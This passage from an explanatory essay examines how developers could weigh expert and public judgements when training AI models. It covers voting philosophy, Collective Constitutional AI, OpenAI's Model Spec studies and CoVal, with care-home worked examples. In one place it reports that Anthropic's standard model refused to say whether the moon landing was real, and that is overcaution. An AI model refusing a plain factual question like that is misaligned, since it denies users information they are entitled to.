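Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities. The developer could decide on tone, since its reputation is at stake. Knowledgeable people could check doses, a sample of the community could say what is offensive, and a representative group could make binding decisions about political controversies. For the care-home responses, this would separate the accuracy of the advice from the question of whether an assistant should recommend anything. The developer must still combine the scores into one, and Coyne acknowledges that someone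 has to decide how much each quality counts.

### Arguments over unequal votes

Philosophers have long debated whether better-informed citizens should have more votes, but they had in mind people who live under the laws they vote on. Developers hire the teachers, whom nobody elects, and many teachers don't know how people will use the model.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that everyone should have a voice in common decisions, but that better-educated people should have more than one vote. He proposed extra votes for graduates and certain occupations, with an examination open to anyone else who wanted to qualify. However, people with extra votes must not be able to outvote everyone else. In a pool of 100 teachers with ten experts, this limit would allow each expert up to nine votes, since the experts' 90 votes would only tie with the other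 90. The experts could change results well below this limit. In the earlier example, ten ethicists with four votes each held only 40 of the 130 votes but still reversed the majority's view.

Mill's argument doesn't apply well here, because he proposed extra votes in a system where nearly everyone would have at least one. Most people who use the student model, or whose lives its advice affects, have no vote in its training. Giving some teachers extra votes would only redistribute influence within a small group.

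Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) rejects the demand that everyone have a vote. He argues that incompetent voters wrong their fellow citizens, just as jurors wrong a defendant when they ignore the evidence and convict. In one respect, the argument applies more easily to teachers. Nobody has a right to a job judging chatbot responses, so a developer who turns away careless applicants takes nothing from them. But Brennan is concerned with governments, which can force people to obey, while a family can ignore a chatbot. His argument becomes more relevant if an agency uses the student model to decide who gets a place in a care home.

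In one scheme Brennan considers, everybody casts one vote, takes a test of basic facts and supplies demographic details. Statisticians then estimate how people would have voted if they had all scored full marks. Suppose, contrary to the earlier assumption, that some care-home teachers don't know the relevant facts. Sixty score badly on the test, and 39 of them prefer A to B. Of the 40 who score well, 16 prefer A. The actual vote is 55 to 45 for A, but B would win 60 to 40 if everyone voted like the well-informed group.

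The estimate could mislead if the well-informed group differs in other ways. Perhaps its members know more because they have looked after a parent, and that experience also changed what they value. The calculation would then count a difference in values as an effect of knowledge. A developer has a better option than a government does, because it can give the 60 teachers the facts and ask them again.

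In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund rejects the step from "you know better" to "you are in charge", which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He also warns that educated people as a group may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. That warning applies fully here, since a pool of ethicists from similar universities could share such a bias. His point about authority matters less when the student model only gives advice, because nobody has to follow the advice. When the model makes decisions about people, those people can ask why an expert, or the company that hired the expert, should be in charge.

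Egalitarian philosophers defend equal votes more directly. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano observes that people's judgements about justice tend to reflect their own interests and backgrounds. When people disagree about rules they must share, he argues, giving them an equal say treats them as equals in a way everyone can see. Niko Kolodny's two-part *Rule Over None* (2014) justifies democracy as a way to avoid social hierarchy, in which some people stand above others because they have more power over common decisions.

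Neither argument requires equal votes among contractors. Christiano cares about equality among the people who have to live with a decision, so equal weights for 40 contractors do nothing for millions of users without a vote. Kolodny's concern applies most directly to the developer, which hires the teachers, writes their instructions and can dismiss them. Setting every w_i to the same value leaves that power in place. A random sample of the affected public comes closer to what both philosophers want, because everyone has the same chance of being chosen. The people chosen also need to know what they are deciding. Coyne's suggested wording, which asks whether the system should be able to produce a response at all, makes that clearer than asking which response is better.

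Hélène Landemore defends equal votes because she thinks they lead to better decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large, inclusive group can outperform a few experts because its members think about problems in different ways. For numerical estimates, a simple identity shows how variety can help:

$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(s_i-c)^2,$$

where θ is the true value, s_i is person i's estimate and c is the group's average. The group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates.

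Suppose 30% of new residents leave a care home within a year. Three specialists estimate 20%, 22% and 24%, so their average is 8 points too low. Three people with different backgrounds estimate 10%, 30% and 53%. Their individual errors are larger on average, but their combined estimate of 31% is only one point off because the errors fall on both sides of the truth and nearly cancel. If each of them had guessed 30 points higher, their estimates would have been just as varied, but their average would have been 31 points off.

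Landemore's argument supports diverse pools for questions with correct answers, and she assumes that political questions have better and worse answers too. Her argument also relies on discussion, through which people hear considerations they had missed. Teachers normally work alone, so a developer who wanted this benefit would have to let them confer. Screening applicants for agreement with staff would remove much of the pool's diversity.

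### Fair principles and the limits of preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that people will continue to disagree about morality. He concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to identify whose moral judgement is best. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues draw on this argument in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) to defend asking the public. They emphasise fair procedures, which give no party an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike a principle may still accept it if they accept how the group chose it.

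Gabriel discusses several ways to find such principles. One is to look for values that different moral traditions share, such as respect for human rights. Shared values could rule out lying to a family about a care home, but they wouldn't settle whether to make a recommendation.

Another is the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, under which people choose without knowing their own position in society. In the earlier max-min example, someone who doesn't know whether they will be one of the 55 or one of the 45 will choose a student that always gives B if they want the highest expected satisfaction, which is 0.78. If they want to protect themselves against the worse outcome, they will choose the mixture of A and B that guarantees 0.714. People behind the veil can't favour their own group, but their choice still depends on their attitude to risk. Gabriel also considers social choice,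 which again requires choosing a voting rule.

None of these approaches settles what teachers should judge. Gabriel points out that people's preferences can rest on false information, involve harm to others, or adapt to unfair circumstances. Someone who has never had help caring for a parent, for instance, may not ask for it. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, add that a preference between two responses mixes what a person wants with what they expect to happen. In their example, Alice wants a chatbot to maximise the chance that a user survives a health crisis, but because she lacks medical training, she may choose a response that lowers it. Two people who want the same outcome can also vote for different responses because they predict different results.

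In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture everything people value, and that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A care-home adviser might then have obligations like a social worker's, including not pressing a family towards a decision. This gives a reason for choosing B that doesn't depend on how many teachers prefer it. But the people negotiating those standards may also disagree, and they will need a way to settle it.

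### Asking the public

The best-documented attempt to involve the public is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. It builds on a method in which an AI teacher compares responses using a list of written principles, called a constitution, and the student is trained on those comparisons. The public therefore writes principles for the AI teacher instead of judging responses.

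The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match by race because the survey company didn't track it, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and otherwise unsuitable statements, leaving 275. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution couldn't give the model that ability.

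An algorithm then sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the product of its approval rates in the groups:

$$\text{score}(s)=\prod_g P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

The size of each group doesn't affect a statement's score. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement can't reach 0.723 unless at least 72.3% of each group approves of it, so either group can block it. If all 55 care-home teachers wanted the chatbot to make recommendations and none of the other 45 did, the score would be zero. A statement approved by 80% of one group and all of the other would pass.

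The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, this model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

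Human raters gave the public model an Elo score of 0 for harmlessness and the standard model a score of 22, a lead that means winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant, and its direction is unclear because the paper's results table labels the same figures "harmfulness". It is also unclear how closely either model followed its constitution, because the researchers could not measure this directly.

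On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's emphasis on impartiality. So a student can resemble people less because it follows their wishes about how a chatbot should behave, and a developer who tries to match the public's opinions may be giving people something they didn't ask for.

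The researchers chose the scoring rule and the cut-off, reworded the statements and left the trained model to resolve conflicts between principles. The participants didn't decide what Anthropic would release. According to its Claude 3 model card (2024), the company added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

OpenAI has focused on its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a fuller account, describing about 1,000 participants from 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. All could read English, and each ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree.

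A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average, but less often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model had previously been trained on human preferences, which OpenAI says probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training.

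Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally and accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less likely to accept changes to rules that users and developers can't override. Reviewers had reasons to look beyond the rankings, since participants judged one prompt at a time and weren't asked to consider risks such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI used AI models to check proposals against participants' rankings and written explanations, but it didn't ask participants whether the final versions matched what they had meant.

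In Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers used the same study to find out why people preferred certain responses. Participants rated six possible criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion counts in proportion to

$$\bar a\,n^{1/4},$$

where ā is its average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. Only the author rated an added criterion. So if one person writes a criterion and gives it 10, it counts as much as one that 16 people rate at 5 on average.

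Opposing ratings largely cancel out in this formula. If 55 people rate "make a recommendation" at 10 and 45 rate it at −10, the average is 1 and the criterion counts for about 3.2. The lone author's criterion counts three times as much. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. In both versions, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response slightly more than 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a tool for studying disagreement and measuring models' behaviour, and don't claim it represents what everyone wants.

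These projects all work best where people agree. Collective Constitutional AI excludes statements that either group rejects, OpenAI says its 2025 work focused on shared preferences, and the short version of CoVal removes conflicting criteria. This is a sensible way to find widely acceptable principles, but it leaves the most contested questions to other parts of training, which the company controls. In Coyne's terms, the public has so far provided evidence but has not exercised authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text.

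According to a research agenda published by Lawfare, there is no established process for the public to contest such documents in an inclusive and representative way. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves its precise form open. A council could have authority in Coyne's sense if developers agreed in advance to follow its decisions, including ones they disliked.

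### Experts on facts, everyone on values

One compromise is to give experts more weight on facts and everyone equal weight on values. Christiano proposed a similar division of labour for democracy, in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. Konya and colleagues tested a version of it for chatbot conversations about mental health.

About 300 Americans discussed what the chatbot should achieve, and GPT-4 turned widely supported statements into a list of objectives. Seven mental health experts revised the list, and another 300 or so members of the public voted on it. Objectives stayed on the list if more than 75% of voters supported them overall and more than 66% did in every demographic or political group. The final lists had between 96% and 98% support. An earlier process that asked the public about a policy for the chatbot's behaviour had reached 76%.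 Konya and colleagues think the difference may be because people can share aims while disagreeing about how to achieve them. The objectives were also more general, which may have made them easier to support.

The experts then wrote rules for the chatbot and judged whether each one would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, averaged over all the objectives. A language model rates how well a response follows each rule, from −1 to 1, and the response's score is the weighted average of these ratings. If a response fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and fully breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5.

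On 65 test responses, these scores correlated closely with the experts' ratings (0.84). This shows that the rules reproduce expert judgement, but not that they help users, and Konya and colleagues didn't train a student on them. The public ranked the objectives, but the formula gives them all equal weight, which is a value judgement the public didn't make. Suppose every expert thinks a rule will help users feel respected, but half think it will make users less likely to seek urgent care, and the rest expect no effect. The rule's weight is (1 − 0.5)/2, or 0.25, so following it raises the chatbot's score. Someone who cares much more about urgent care than about respect would want to drop the rule.

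A developer could include those priorities by scoring each response as

$$r(y)=\sum_o P(o\mid y)\,u(o),$$

where experts estimate the probability P of each outcome o, and u is the average value that people place on it. Suppose experts think that A gives a family an 80% chance of deciding within a month and a 40% chance of feeling that the decision was its own. For B, the figures are 60% and 80%. A then scores higher if people value ownership of the decision less than half as much as a prompt decision. If the experts lower their last estimate from 80% to 50%, A wins unless people value ownership more than twice as much. Experts can therefore change the result without voting on values, which is legitimate if their estimates are honest.

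Separating beliefs from values can also produce a result that nobody wanted. Suppose half the teachers are 90% sure that care-home staff will supervise a parent closely, and they welcome this. The other half are 90% sure that staff will mostly leave the parent alone, and they welcome that. If staying at home is worth 0, each teacher values the outcome they want at 0.9 and the other at −1.1. All the teachers favour the move, because each expects a gain of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.70. But the average value of each outcome is −0.1, so staying at home scores higher under the formula, whatever probabilities the experts supply.

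In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, under mild conditions, no method that combines people's beliefs separately from their values can always respect unanimous preferences unless one person dictates the result. Their result is less damaging than it seems. The teachers in the example agree only because at least half of them have badly wrong expectations, and some would probably change their minds if they learned the true probability.

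Questions that look factual but include a value judgement are harder to deal with. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make such a judgement whenever they decide that the evidence is strong enough, because the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose doctors agree that a parent who stays at home has a 10% chance of a serious fall, and that a move would prevent it. If a fall is four times as bad as an unnecessary move, the family should choose the move when the risk is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a fall is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. Two doctors who agree on the 10% can therefore disagree about whether staying at home is "safe". If a developer asks experts which advice is safer and gives their answers extra weight, the experts also get extra influence over how bad a fall is judged to be. The developer can avoid this by asking the experts for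 the probability and everyone else how to compare the harms.

Some values don't concern outcomes. The 45 care-home teachers think a machine should not tell a family what to do, even if its advice turns out well. Konya and colleagues allow for this by letting the public set limits on how a chatbot pursues its objectives. A developer who listed only outcomes would exclude these teachers' main objection before anyone voted.

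Someone therefore has to decide which questions are factual, and that decision can matter as much as the weights. Coyne gives the example of who won the 2020 American presidential election. The question has a correct answer, but he would let a representative group decide whether the model should answer it or refuse, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. An expert who sees only a factual question wouldn't send it to that group. Bachmann and colleagues propose that a deliberative council, with expert advice, should decide how much different groups count at each stage, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override public input. Such a council could also decide which questions go to experts, but someone would still have to choose its members and advisers.

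The council could send a question to experts only if most people on each side of a dispute agreed that it was factual, and use equal votes for everything else. This would stop experts from claiming value questions as their own. But it would also let a group that distrusts a drug regulator block expert weighting on whether a trial failed by denying that the question is factual.
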